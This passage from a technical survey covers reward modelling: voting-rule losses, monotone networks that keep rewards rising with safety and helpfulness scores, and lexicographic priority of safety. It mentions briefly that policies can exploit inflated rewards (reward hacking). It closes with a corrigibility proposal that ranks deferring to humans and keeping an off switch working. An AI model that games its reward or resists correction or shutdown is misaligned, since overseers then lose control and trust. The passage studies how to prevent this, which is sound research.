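A developer can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. Without this step, training can violate unanimity even when the directions are uniform, as Hollender and Kraiczy showed by constructing a case in which the lengths vary with direction. Uniform directions are much harder to achieve, because an embedding may have thousands of dimensions and nobody can request a response at a chosen point in it. Stretching the embedding along some of its axes changes neither the voters' preferences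 nor the ranking that fits best, so the data need to meet the assumptions only after some such stretching. Even then, real comparisons may be far from uniform. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest reweighting comparisons, which can also stop near-duplicate responses from counting too much, or collecting more comparisons in directions that have few. They do not yet have an estimate of how many comparisons this would take.

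### Losses that imitate voting rules

Another approach is to replace the Bradley-Terry loss with one whose minimum corresponds to a better voting rule. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose two such losses. Their soft Kemeny loss for a comparison in which a beat b is

loss = σ(−(r(a) − r(b)) / τ)

When τ is small, this is close to 1 if the reward ranks the pair wrongly and close to 0 if it ranks the pair correctly. Minimising the total therefore approximates the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the votes. Their soft Copeland loss replaces the gap in rewards with a score that levels off at a win or a loss, and adds a penalty on large gaps. Apart from that penalty, its sharpest form also counts disagreements, so it seems closer to Kemeny than to Copeland.

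An and colleagues tested the losses on synthetic votes over five to nine options. The soft Kemeny loss came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley-Terry did, and the soft Copeland loss usually found the Copeland winner when the majorities were clear. But each option had its own free score, so the tests left out the shared weights that cause the problems in reward models. An and colleagues list the Kemeny rule for linear rewards as satisfying unanimity, but Ge and colleagues proved that it does not. Both new losses flatten out for large errors, so training can get stuck with a pair of options ranked firmly in the wrong order.

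### Few principles or many annotators

When the voters are a few written principles, which often agree, unanimity deserves priority. Suppose each principle is a direction in the embedding and some change satisfies them all. Then a non-zero linear reward respects unanimity everywhere if and only if it is a weighted sum of the principles' scores with no negative weights. A developer can therefore fit such a sum with the ordinary loss and be guaranteed that it respects unanimity even on new responses, which none of the more elaborate rules guarantees.

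The guarantee is weak, though. In the six-response example, the unrestricted fit gave harmlessness a negative weight, so the restricted fit would set it to exactly zero. A developer who wants harmlessness to count has to set a positive minimum weight. Majority preference is also a doubtful goal for principles, because there is no obvious reason why helpfulness and brevity together should override harmlessness.

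Large groups of annotators rarely all agree, so unanimity rarely applies, and majority labels with a flexible reward model are the practical choice. Majority labels are of little use without several votes per pair. If 60% of the population prefers a, the majority of five labels favours a only 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 85%. The same budget could instead pay for single labels on many more pairs.

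Whether the majority should decide is also a question of values. Halpern and colleagues explain that ordinary Bradley-Terry training, which approximates the Borda count, favours responses that most people find acceptable over those that a narrow majority backs and others oppose. Critics object that this rewards blandness. A majority label is the same for a 51–49 vote as for a unanimous one, so developers worried about answers that a large minority considers harmful have a reason to keep the individual votes.

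## Making a reward monotone in chosen features

A weighted sum with no negative weights never falls when a score rises, but it always lets a gain on one score make up for a loss on another. Suppose one response scores 1 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, another scores 0 and 1, and a balanced one scores 0.5 on both. Every weighted sum gives the balanced response the average of the other two rewards, so it can't rank the balanced response above both. A developer who thinks a response is only as good as its weaker score needs something like min(safety, helpfulness), which gives the balanced response 0.5 and the others 0. In the running example, the minimum is 0.8 for B and C, 0.7 for D and 0.4 for A.

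This function is monotone in both scores, so the developer wants a model that can learn it but can't learn a non-monotone function. The developer can build monotonicity into the network, train an ordinary network and then prove that it is monotone, or penalise violations during training.

### Non-negative weights

The simplest monotone network has no negative weights and uses only non-decreasing activation functions. The constants added inside each unit can have either sign.

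With ReLU units, such a network can represent only convex functions, whose graphs never bend downwards. Mikulincer and Reichman (2024) give a short proof in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives a convex function, and so does applying ReLU to one, so every layer's outputs are convex. A convex function's value halfway between two inputs is never more than the average of its values at those inputs. Like a weighted sum, the network therefore cannot rank the balanced response above both lopsided ones. However large the network is, its estimate of min(safety, helpfulness) must be off by at least 0.25 on at least one of the three responses.

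Convexity also rules out diminishing returns, which developers may well want. With diminishing returns, raising safety from 0.2 to 0.4 matters more than raising it from 0.8 to 1. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) criticises even ordinary weighted averages because they keep rewarding improvements in scores that are already high.

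Older monotone networks avoided the problem by using S-shaped activation functions such as the sigmoid. These level off at both ends, which slows training and limits how large the output can get. Sartor and colleagues instead alternate ReLU with its mirror image, −ReLU(−x), which equals x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. ReLU is flat for negative inputs and its mirror image is flat for positive ones, so together they can approximate a step from 0 to 1 at any threshold.

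Steps are enough to build min(safety, helpfulness) without negative weights. For each threshold 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, one unit tests whether safety reaches it, another tests whether helpfulness does, and a third outputs 1 only if both do. Counting the thresholds that both scores reach and multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.8 for B and 0.4 for A. Finer thresholds reduce the rounding error on other responses.

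Sartor and colleagues proved that four layers of this alternating kind can match any monotone function on any finite set of points. They also dropped the restriction on weights by multiplying positive weights by σ(x) and negative weights by σ(−x), where σ is the activation function. Both products rise with x, so the layer is monotone whatever signs the weights have. It also trains well from standard starting values.

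### Minima, grids and integrals

A min-max network, which Joseph Sill proposed in the 1990s, computes several groups of linear functions with non-negative weights, then takes the maximum within each group and the minimum across groups. It can approximate any monotone function, and it needs only two groups of one function each to represent min(safety, helpfulness). However, *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* reports that the design does not work well in practice. This is probably because a single linear function determines the output at any given input, so each training example adjusts only that function.

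Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, credits a smooth version from 2024 with fixing this. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, combine the min-max idea with small monotone networks and use the result to prove that physical systems stay out of unsafe states. The proof for a network of 13,659 oscillators modelled on a power grid took about 13 minutes, so a large number of inputs is not an obstacle in itself.

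A lattice stores the reward at the points of a grid and interpolates between them. With two scores, the coarsest grid has four corners. The reward is monotone if raising either score, from one corner to the next, never lowers the value, and training can enforce this with linear inequalities. For example, if the value is 1 at the corner where both scores are 1, and 0 at the other three, the reward is safety × helpfulness, which is 0.72 for B and 0.36 for A. Companies already use lattice models to rank items in commercial products, according to Tan. Their weakness is that the number of stored values grows exponentially with the number of scores. With ten scores, a grid with two points per score has 1,024 values and one with five points per score has nearly 10 million, so larger models combine many small lattices that each cover a few scores.

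Antoine Wehenkel and Gilles Louppe introduced another construction in 2019, which gets monotonicity by integrating a positive function:

r = c(helpfulness) + ∫ g(t, helpfulness) dt, with t running from 0 to the safety score

Here c can be any function and g any network whose output is always positive. The slope of the reward in safety is g, so the reward strictly rises with safety. However, the model has to evaluate g at many points for each response. The formula also doesn't guarantee that the reward rises with helpfulness, since g may fall as helpfulness rises, so it works best when the reward must be monotone in only one score.

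### A bounded network plus a linear term

Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, allow weights of either sign but limit how steep the network can be. Let g be a network whose slope in every input lies between −λ and λ. The reward adds a linear term in the scores that should be monotone:

r(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of the chosen scores)

The proof takes one line. For each chosen score xᵢ,

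∂r/∂xᵢ = ∂g/∂xᵢ + λ ≥ −λ + λ = 0

Training keeps g within its limit by rescaling the weights of each layer. Other inputs, such as length, go into g but not into the linear term, so the reward can rise or fall with them.

In the running example, λ = 0.5 and g = −0.5 · |safety − helpfulness| give exactly min(safety, helpfulness):

| Response | Linear term | g | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | −0.25 | 0.40 |
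| B and C | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.70 |

Suppose careless annotators consistently favour less safe responses. Training pushes g's slope in safety down to −λ, where it cancels the linear term. The reward then stops depending on safety, but it can't fall as safety rises. A developer who wants it to rise can multiply the safety score in the linear term by λ + 0.1 instead of λ, which guarantees that the reward's slope in safety is at least 0.1.

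The slope also has an upper limit of 2λ. A leads B by only 0.1 on safety, so A's reward can exceed B's by at most 0.2 · λ, even if helpfulness has no effect on the reward in that range. If 95% of annotators prefer A to B, the gap under the Bradley-Terry model should be about 3, so λ has to be at least about 15.

The limit has to apply to each of g's slopes separately. If it applied to the combined length of all the slopes, g could not have a slope of −λ in both scores at once, and the reward could never be flat in both. ReLU networks under such weight limits cannot represent |x|, which g needs here, so Nolte and colleagues use units that sort pairs of values. Networks of these units can approximate any monotone function with bounded slopes, although the proof covers a slightly different weight limit from the one that worked best in their tests. The LHCb experiment at CERN uses the design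 to decide in real time which particle collisions to record.

### Searching for violations

Ordinary networks often violate monotonicity. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, the researchers trained networks on several small datasets and found violations at up to half of the data points in one about cars' fuel economy, and up to 98% in another. But an ordinary network can also be monotone without looking it. Take

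r = safety + helpfulness − ReLU(safety + helpfulness − 1)

which rises to 1 and then stays there. The minus sign means that a check for negative weights would reject it. To see that it is monotone, one has to look at the slopes. While the ReLU unit is off, the slope in each score is 1. Once it switches on, the slope is 1 − 1 = 0.

*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* automates this check. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the slope in any input is a sum with one term for each unit that is on. The method gives each unit a variable that equals 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and links these variables to the inputs through linear inequalities. It then uses mixed-integer programming, a type of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers, to find the lowest slope anywhere in the input range. If that slope is zero or more, the network is monotone. The solver can stop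 early once it has shown that the slope can't be negative.

Networks trained this way use negative weights. In one certified network, the product of the weights was negative along 42,972 of 100,000 paths from input to output, so a check of the weights' signs alone would have failed to certify it.

The computation needed for verification grows quickly with the number of hidden units, because n units can be on or off in up to 2ⁿ combinations. Verification took under 4 seconds for 100 units on a 48-core machine, but exact verification becomes impractical at around 1,000. For deeper networks, the method checks the layers two at a time. This keeps each problem small but rejects networks that are monotone overall if any pair is not, so training has to make every pair of layers monotone.

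Better solvers are unlikely to remove this limit. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that checking a ReLU network for monotonicity is co-NP-complete, as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution. The proof turns a formula into a network g(z) that outputs 0 everywhere if the formula has no solution and reaches 1 if it has one. It then adds an input t between 0 and 1 and computes ReLU(g(z) − t). Where g is 0, the output is 0 for every t, and where g is positive, the output falls as t rises. The new network is therefore monotone (non-decreasing) in t only if the formula has no solution. All known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case, and networks with sigmoid units are even harder to check. Trained networks may be easier to check than the worst case, but this isn't guaranteed.

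*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* describes a tool, COMET, that uses a different kind of solver to find pairs of inputs that violate monotonicity. COMET adds these to the training data with corrected labels and trains the network again. This may never remove every violation, so COMET can also correct each prediction as the network makes it. It returns the network's highest output over all inputs that are no higher than the current one on the monotone features and identical on the rest. Raising a monotone feature only adds inputs to this set, so the corrected output can't fall. For example, if a reward model gives D 0.6 and C only 0.5, although C is better on both scores and equally long, C's corrected reward is at least 0.6.

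The correction hardly changed accuracy. It took a few seconds per prediction on the fuel-economy data, while a search for any violating pair took 48 minutes. But training a policy requires a reward for every response it generates, and at 3 seconds each, a million responses would take 35 days on one machine. The time increases with the size of the network.

The correction can also spread errors. If the reward model wrongly gives an unsafe response a high reward, the correction raises the rewards of safer responses to match. COMET also describes a version that instead lowers each score to the lowest score among inputs at least as high on the monotone features. This version is probably better for a reward model, because it never adds reward that a policy could exploit.

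### What a penalty misses

The penalty in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* is an average over random inputs:

penalty = average of max(0, −slope)²

The penalty is zero where the reward rises and largest where the reward falls steeply. Because it is an average, it can be close to zero while a small region still violates the axiom. Each training step tests 1,024 random inputs. If violations fill 0.1% of the input space, one step has a 36% chance of missing them all. Later steps draw new samples and would soon find a region of that size, but with many inputs a region can be far smaller. With ten inputs, for example, a region covering a tenth of each input's range fills only one ten-billionth of the space. The researchers also found that the plain penalty always left some slopes slightly below zero, so they modified it with a small positive constant.

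Checks on a finished model can miss violations for a similar reason. A developer might take one response, vary each score in turn and plot the reward. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* gives a counterexample from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. For one person, changing any single monotone feature, such as the number of earlier convictions, had the expected effect on the predicted risk, but lowering several of these features together raised the risk. The plots missed this violation because they varied only one feature at a time.

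Tan compared the approaches on simulated credit histories. Models that were monotone by construction had no violations in 128,724 test pairs each, while models trained with a penalty had some.

### Depth and size

Mikulincer and Reichman studied how requiring non-negative weights affects the depth and size a network needs. Their networks use threshold units, which output 1 if their weighted input reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. An unrestricted network needs only two layers of these units to fit any finite dataset, but a monotone one may need more.

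The function min(safety, helpfulness) shows why. It gives 0 to responses at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0.5 to the balanced response at (0.5, 0.5). In a two-layer monotone network, a unit that is on at (0, 0) is on everywhere, so it only adds a constant. Any other unit that is on at the balanced response has two weights whose average reaches its threshold. The larger weight then reaches it alone, so the unit is also on at (1, 0) or (0, 1). The balanced response can therefore beat (0, 0) only if a lopsided response beats it too. (Mikulincer and Reichman's own example leaves out the response at (0, 0). A two-layer network can then fit the other three by subtracting a constant from its output.)

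Four layers are always enough. For n responses with d scores each, Mikulincer and Reichman need dn + 2n units, which is 4,000 for 1,000 responses with two scores. They also give a number of units that suffices to approximate a monotone function over the whole range of scores, to within an error of ε:

(d + 2) · (L · √d / ε)^d

where L limits the function's steepness. With L = 1 and ε = 0.05, this is 3,200 units for two scores and about 10¹⁹ for ten.

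Many functions need far fewer units than this, but some need a huge monotone network. Mikulincer and Reichman proved that an unrestricted network can approximate certain monotone functions with a moderate number of units, while any monotone threshold network needs a number that grows exponentially with a power of d. They derived this from a classic result that some logic circuits become exponentially larger if they can't use negation.

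Non-negative weights are therefore acceptable for a reward with only a safety and a helpfulness score, but they might work poorly for a rubric with dozens of criteria. The theorem doesn't apply to certified networks or to the design of Nolte and colleagues, because both allow negative weights.

### Recent comparisons

Researchers usually test monotone networks on small tables of data in which a few columns should have a monotone effect:

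| Design | Reoffending, accuracy | Loan default, accuracy | Heart disease, accuracy | Fuel economy, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified network (2020) | 68.8% | 65.2% | – | – |
| Bounded network plus linear term (2023) | 69.3% | 65.4% | 89.6% | 7.58 |
| Activation chosen by sign of weight (2025) | 69.5% | 65.4% | 94% | 7.34 |
| Monotone Kolmogorov-Arnold network (2026) | 69.6% | 65.5% | 89.6% | 6.7 |

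The 2025 results are from Sartor and colleagues, and the 2026 results are from *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* by Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network learns a whole curve for each connection instead of a single weight. Krasnov and colleagues keep every curve rising by setting each coefficient to the previous one plus an exponential, which is always positive. A developer can then plot the curves to see how each input affects the result.

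Accuracy gives little reason to prefer one design over another. The two largest gains since 2020 that can be computed from the table are each under one percentage point. The 2026 network has the lowest error on fuel economy, but its results varied by ±4.2, so the lead means little. Krasnov and colleagues also left Sartor and colleagues' results out of their comparison, including the higher score on heart disease.

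They also proved that a monotone network can sort data into the same clusters as an unrestricted network, using at most twice as many output features. But the theorem guarantees only that the same inputs stay close together, so it doesn't limit how much worse a reward can become when it is made monotone.

Tan objects to the usual comparison of monotone networks with unrestricted ones. It measures the performance lost by guaranteeing monotonicity, but banks already have that guarantee because they feed simple monotone summaries of a credit history into a monotone scoring model. Tan therefore compared only monotone models. Learning the summaries from data improved AUC, a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking, by up to 0.019 over a fixed set of summaries. The difference from the strongest hand-made alternative was never more than 0.004.

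The equivalent test for reward models would compare a monotone network with a rubric whose weights have fixed signs, like the one Gaebler and colleagues built. No such comparison seems to have been published, so it is hard to say whether the network's extra flexibility is worth having.

### From scores to text

None of these methods works directly on text, because words are not quantities that can rise or fall. The monotone part of the reward has to take named scores as input, and these usually come from a judge model.

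The guarantee becomes almost meaningless if the network also takes the response's embedding as input, which a developer might add so that the reward can reflect qualities no score covers. Feature monotonicity concerns a change in the safety score with everything else fixed, but the embedding also carries information about safety. The reward could rise slightly with the safety score, satisfying the axiom, but fall steeply along a direction in the embedding that tracks safety, so that safer responses get lower rewards. To get a meaningful guarantee, the developer has to leave out the response's embedding, which means that nothing the scores miss can affect the reward. The prompt's embedding can be included because all responses to a prompt share it.

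Some reward models already have roughly this form. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) describes models that predict a score for each of several attributes and take a weighted sum of the scores. The weights are either fixed or, as in ArmoRM, computed by a small network called a gating network. If the gating network takes only the prompt as input and never produces a negative weight, the reward is monotone in every score among responses to the same prompt.

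If the weights also depend on the response, non-negative weights are not enough to make the reward monotone. Suppose the weight on safety equals the safety score s, and the weight on helpfulness h is 1 − s, so that the reward is s · s + (1 − s) · h. With h at 0.9, raising safety from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the reward from 0.76 to 0.70.

Rubric rewards are the other common case. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares a weighted sum of separate verdicts with a judge model that reads all the criteria and gives one overall score. The sum is monotone in the verdicts if no weight is negative, but the judge's score is not guaranteed to be. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs* (2026) lists monotonicity among four requirements for its reward, which is built from yes-or-no verdicts. Yazdani and colleagues assume that a single underlying quality drives all the verdicts, and show that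 the expected total of rubric points then rises strictly with that quality.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) multiplies the weighted sum by a gate. The gate is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score between 0.5 and 1, and is 1 otherwise. Good scores elsewhere therefore can't make up for an essential failure. Raising a score can change the gate from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0, so the reward is monotone as long as no weight is negative. If the sum could fall below zero, changing the gate to 1 might lower the reward.

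This gate and the discount that Lv and colleagues apply when a prerequisite fails come closest to a non-linear monotone layer on named scores. In both, the developers chose the formula by hand. Reward models that learn its shape from preferences, with a min-max network, a lattice or a bounded network on top of the scores, seem to be very rare, if there are any. (The model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) sounds similar but produces rewards that are never negative. Such a reward can still fall as safety rises.)

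### Features that are good only up to a point

Making a reward monotone in a feature helps only if quality really is monotone in that feature. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* likewise notes that imposing monotonicity improves accuracy only when it matches the real relationship. The quality of a medical answer, for example, is not monotone in the number of caveats. An answer with none may be dangerous, one with a couple is better, and one with twenty is useless.

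Suppose responses with few, moderate and many caveats have true values of 0, 1 and 0, and the data contain equal numbers of each. The non-decreasing reward with the smallest squared error gives them 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Training a policy on this reward doesn't favour a moderate number of caveats over many, and if the method forces a strict rise, training favours many. Extra labels can't correct the mistake, because a non-decreasing reward can't score many caveats below a moderate number.

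A monotone reward can be flat, so it can handle a feature that stops mattering above some level. If a feature becomes harmful above some level, the developer can leave it unconstrained, or replace it with its distance from a target and require the reward to fall as that distance grows. The developer can also score too little and too much of the feature as separate faults, as Gaebler and colleagues did with harshness and softness.

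Whether a reward rises with one feature can also depend on another. The STAIR formula, R = S · H + 2S, always rises with safety but rises with helpfulness only when the response is safe. Declaring helpfulness monotone would rule this formula out, so a developer who wants a reward like it would declare only safety monotone.

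## Putting one objective strictly before another

A reward that rises with safety can still let helpfulness outweigh it. Even min(safety, helpfulness) ranks A, the safest response in the running example, last. If safety must come first, A must rank above B and C, and D must rank last.

### Why one number cannot express it

In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no real-valued function can represent a strict priority over two continuous scores. No reward r(s, h) can therefore represent a strict priority between safety s and helpfulness h if each can take any value from 0 to 1.

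1. At each safety level s, helpfulness breaks ties, so r(s, 1) > r(s, 0). The rewards at that level therefore span an interval.
2. If s′ is higher than s, the least helpful response at s′ must still beat the most helpful one at s, so r(s′, 0) > r(s, 1). Intervals for different safety levels never overlap.
3. Every interval contains a fraction. Picking one from each gives every safety level a fraction of its own.
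4. One can number all the fractions 1, 2, 3 and so on, but no such list can include every real number between 0 and 1. There are too few fractions for all the safety levels, so r cannot exist.

Strict priority also violates continuity, one of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Suppose the developer compares gambles by average safety first and average helpfulness second. A is better than B and B is better than D, so continuity requires some mixture of A and D to be exactly as good as B. A mixture that gives A with probability p and D otherwise has average safety 0.7 + 0.2p, so it is better than B when p is above 0.5 and worse when p is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5 it is as safe as B, but its average helpfulness is 0.6 against B's 0.9, so it is still worse, and no value of p makes the two equally good.

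Also in 1954, Melvin Hausner showed that preferences satisfying the other three axioms correspond to a list of utilities, compared in order. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extended his theorem to decisions made over many steps. In their simplest case, one outcome is so bad that any gamble that risks it is worse than any gamble that doesn't. An agent then prefers the gamble with the higher probability of avoiding that outcome, and breaks ties by the expected utility of the other outcomes. They also proved that, under standard conditions, some policy that never randomises is best from every starting point. Constrained goals, which violate independence as well as continuity, do not always have such a policy.

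### When a weight is enough

Debreu's argument requires infinitely many safety levels, but scores used in practice have limited precision, so it does not apply to them. In the running example, the reward w · safety + helpfulness ranks A first when w is above 5. In general, if safety scores come in steps of δ and helpfulness scores span a range H, any w above H/δ puts safety first for every pair of responses. With steps of 0.01 and helpfulness between 0 and 1, any weight above 100 works.

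Such a weight makes training difficult. With w = 101, A's reward exceeds B's by 9.6, and with β = 5 the policy formula multiplies A's odds against B by e^48, or about 7 · 10²⁰. The starting model then hardly matters, and the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy close to it. Dividing every reward by 102, to give a scale from 0 to 1, makes the gaps moderate again but nearly removes the effect of helpfulness. Between two equally safe responses, a lead of 0.5 in helpfulness would then improve the odds by only 2.5%, compared with about twelvefold without the division. A network trained to predict the combined reward has a similar problem, because an error of 1% of the scale is larger than the entire effect of helpfulness.

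The weight also puts safety first only when comparing individual responses, whereas policy training maximises the average reward. Suppose a change to the policy lowers the safety score of one response in a hundred by 0.01 and raises the helpfulness score of every response by 0.5. The average reward loses about 0.01 through safety and gains 0.5 through helpfulness, so training favours the change. No finite weight rules out every such trade-off, because average safety can fall by arbitrarily small amounts.

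### Optimising separate rewards in order

One can avoid these problems by never combining the rewards. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that estimates, separately for each reward, the total that each action will lead to. It chooses an action as follows:

1. Keep the actions whose estimate for the first reward is within a tolerance τ of the best.
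2. Among those, keep the actions within τ of the best on the second reward, and so on down the list.
3. Pick at random from what remains.

The tolerance is needed because learned estimates almost never tie exactly, and without ties the second reward would never count.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges to a policy that is optimal in the strict order. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and learning that tries every action in every state infinitely often. It also requires τ to be smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions, which nobody knows in advance. (Read literally, this condition excludes exact ties, the only case in which the second reward matters. The minimum is presumably meant to cover unequal values only.)

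For any other τ, the guarantee is weaker. In the limit, the policy's expected total on the first reward falls short of the optimum by at most τ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies the weight of each successive step. If τ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and each step can earn up to 1, the shortfall is at most 1 out of a possible total of 100. The same bound holds for the second reward, but not for later ones.

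Another version trains a policy network directly. It maximises the first reward, then maximises the second while an adaptive multiplier keeps the first near the level already reached. It has the same convergence guarantee, if any, as the underlying training algorithm.

Skalse and colleagues tested both versions on three simulated tasks in which the first objective was to avoid a penalty. In a grid with unsafe squares, where random pushes sometimes moved the agent, one of their algorithms was the safest tested but earned no reward. On a busy road intersection, every algorithm collided about as often as an agent acting at random. The lexicographic ones still learned to reach their destination more often, which Skalse and colleagues describe as failing gracefully. A developer who put safety first might prefer that a car stay parked if it fails to learn to drive safely.

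### Tolerances and thresholds

Applying a tolerance to pairs of responses can produce a cycle. Suppose the running example also includes a response E, with a safety of 0.8 and a helpfulness of 0.6, and safety scores within 0.15 of each other count as tied. E beats A and D beats E, in each case by being more helpful, but A beats D because it is safer by 0.2. No reward function can represent this cycle. The algorithm above avoids the cycle by comparing every option with the safest one available, but the winner between two options can then depend on a third. E wins when A, D and E are all available, but D wins when A is missing.

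A fixed threshold avoids the cycle. The developer treats every safety score above 0.75 as 0.75, so A, B and C tie on safety and helpfulness decides. B and C now beat A. D fails the threshold and stays last, although it is twice as helpful as A. If safety alone ranks the responses below the threshold, a single number is enough:

R = helpfulness, if safety is at least 0.75
R = safety − 1, otherwise

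This gives B and C a reward of 0.9, A 0.4 and D −0.3, without any large weight. However, extra safety above 0.75 adds no reward, and small errors near the threshold have large effects. If a response has a helpfulness of 0.9 and the judge scores its safety at 0.74 instead of 0.76, its reward falls from 0.9 to −0.26.

### Thresholds over many steps

Thresholds are harder to use when an agent acts over many steps. The usual method, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, estimates each action's future total for every objective and filters the actions by threshold. Researchers already knew that it fails when the first objective gives rewards along the way, because it doesn't count rewards already collected. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, found that it also fails on a very common kind of task, where the agent must reach a goal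 and should also take a good route.

Their example is a small maze. The direct route takes two steps and crosses a penalty square, while a detour takes four steps and avoids it. Reaching the goal is worth 1, and the discount factor is γ. If the threshold is 1, only the final step into the goal meets it, so before that step the agent considers only the goal and ignores the penalty. Without discounting, every action meets the threshold because the goal remains reachable afterwards, so the agent may never reach it.

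Replacing the threshold with a tolerance doesn't help. With γ = 0.9, the direct route from the start is worth 0.9 and the detour is worth 0.9³, or 0.729, so the tolerance must be at least 0.171 to permit the detour. Next to the goal, entering is worth 1, and bumping into the wall before entering is worth 0.9, so the tolerance must be below 0.1, or the agent may bump into the wall forever. In this maze, a tolerance can meet both conditions only if γ is below about 0.62, but developers usually set γ close to 1.

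Tercan and Prabhu propose several repairs. One adds the amount collected or spent so far to the agent's input, much as a driver with a toll budget keeps track of what is left. They prove that an ordinary single reward can then rank journeys exactly as the thresholded priority does. This works well for one threshold, but with several, the developer must first find out how many the agent can meet together. Another repair estimates the first objective by assuming that the agent will take the action the second objective favours. This removes the endless loops, but the estimates can oscillate.

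Their main proposal drops the estimates and adjusts the policy's weights directly. Training improves the first objective until it reaches its threshold, then turns to the second. If the direction that most improves the second objective would harm the first, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest direction that stays within a set angle of the first objective's own direction of improvement. A narrower angle protects the first objective more. For smooth, concave objectives and small enough steps, they prove that the objectives already dealt with never get worse. In the maze experiments, the older method fails completely. The new one does better but is not yet dependable, even for mazes. It found a policy with a 90% success rate in 7 of 10 runs on one task and 4 of 10 on the other.

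These failures arise from choosing actions one at a time, so they do not affect a reward that scores a complete chatbot response. They matter for agents that carry out long tasks.

### Priority in a language model's training data

For language models, the priority can go into the comparisons instead of the algorithm. In *SPA*, Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026) do this without human labels, using a method they call self-priority alignment. The model writes several responses to each prompt and scores each from 1 to 10 for harmlessness and for helpfulness. It then reads all the responses with their scores and writes an improved one. Huang and colleagues keep the prompt only if the improved response beats every other on both scores and the scores don't vary too much. From the remaining responses they form pairs in which the preferred one is more harmless, or equally harmless and more helpful. A variant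 of direct preference optimisation then trains the model on these pairs.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, starting from only 300 prompts for each of two safety datasets. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge, average scores out of 10 changed as follows:

| Model and dataset | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, SafeRLHF | 8.52 → 9.48 | 5.74 → 7.13 |
| Llama, WildGuard | 6.80 → 8.22 | 5.94 → 6.40 |
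| Mistral, SafeRLHF | 7.95 → 9.42 | 7.16 → 8.37 |
| Mistral, WildGuard | 4.94 → 5.19 | 5.05 → 5.22 |

In a version that puts honesty first, GPT-4o's score for Llama's honesty rose from 6.30 to 7.75, and helpfulness hardly changed. But when Huang and colleagues trained Llama on SafeRLHF and tested it on WildGuard, the harmlessness score from GPT-4o rose from 8.22 to 9.29, while the helpfulness score fell from 6.11 to 5.26.

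The strict priority itself probably did not produce the gains. One baseline built its pairs from a weighted sum in which harmlessness counted nine times as much as helpfulness. On SafeRLHF, as scored by GPT-4o, it matched the method's harmlessness (9.90) but was less helpful, at 6.17 against the method's 7.14. With whole-number scores from 1 to 10, two responses can differ in helpfulness by at most 9 points, so a weight of 9 already ranks them as strict priority would, except for ties in the most extreme case. The method's advantage in helpfulness must therefore come from something else, probably the improved responses and the filtering.

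The priority is also only approximate, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. They prove that a large enough weight reproduces the strict order, but for a different loss from the one they train with. The loss they train with weights each pair by an amount that grows with the difference between the two responses' total scores, where the total is harmlessness plus helpfulness. Suppose the preferred response scores 9 for harmlessness and 4 for helpfulness, and the rejected one scores 6 and 7. Both totals are 13, so the pair gets a weight of zero, even though it is the kind of pair in which safety has to override helpfulness.

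### Five objectives in order

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies ordered objectives to corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. He argues that ordinary RLHF cannot ensure this, because it merges every norm into one learned score. His proposal keeps five scores separate, each of which a developer could learn on its own:

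1. deferring to the human
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing the task

The agent maximises the weighted sum of these scores, with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0. If the task score lies between −B and B, and c is the smallest non-zero penalty for irreversible effects, the weights must also satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + B · α₅
α₃ > α₄/2 + B · α₅
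α₄ > (2B / c) · α₅

The theorem covers a one-round game in which the assistant can act at once, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. Under these conditions, every optimal policy waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects, and it does the task as well as it can within those limits. For B = 1 and c = 0.1, the weights 80, 50, 40, 30 and 1 qualify.

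Nayebi calls this sum lexicographic, but it is another weighted sum that matches a strict priority order only within this game. With the weights above, telling the truth instead of lying adds 80 points, while losing the off switch subtracts at most 50. The theorem still holds because waiting never disables the switch in this game. If the assistant had to lie to keep the switch, the same weights would favour telling the truth and losing it.

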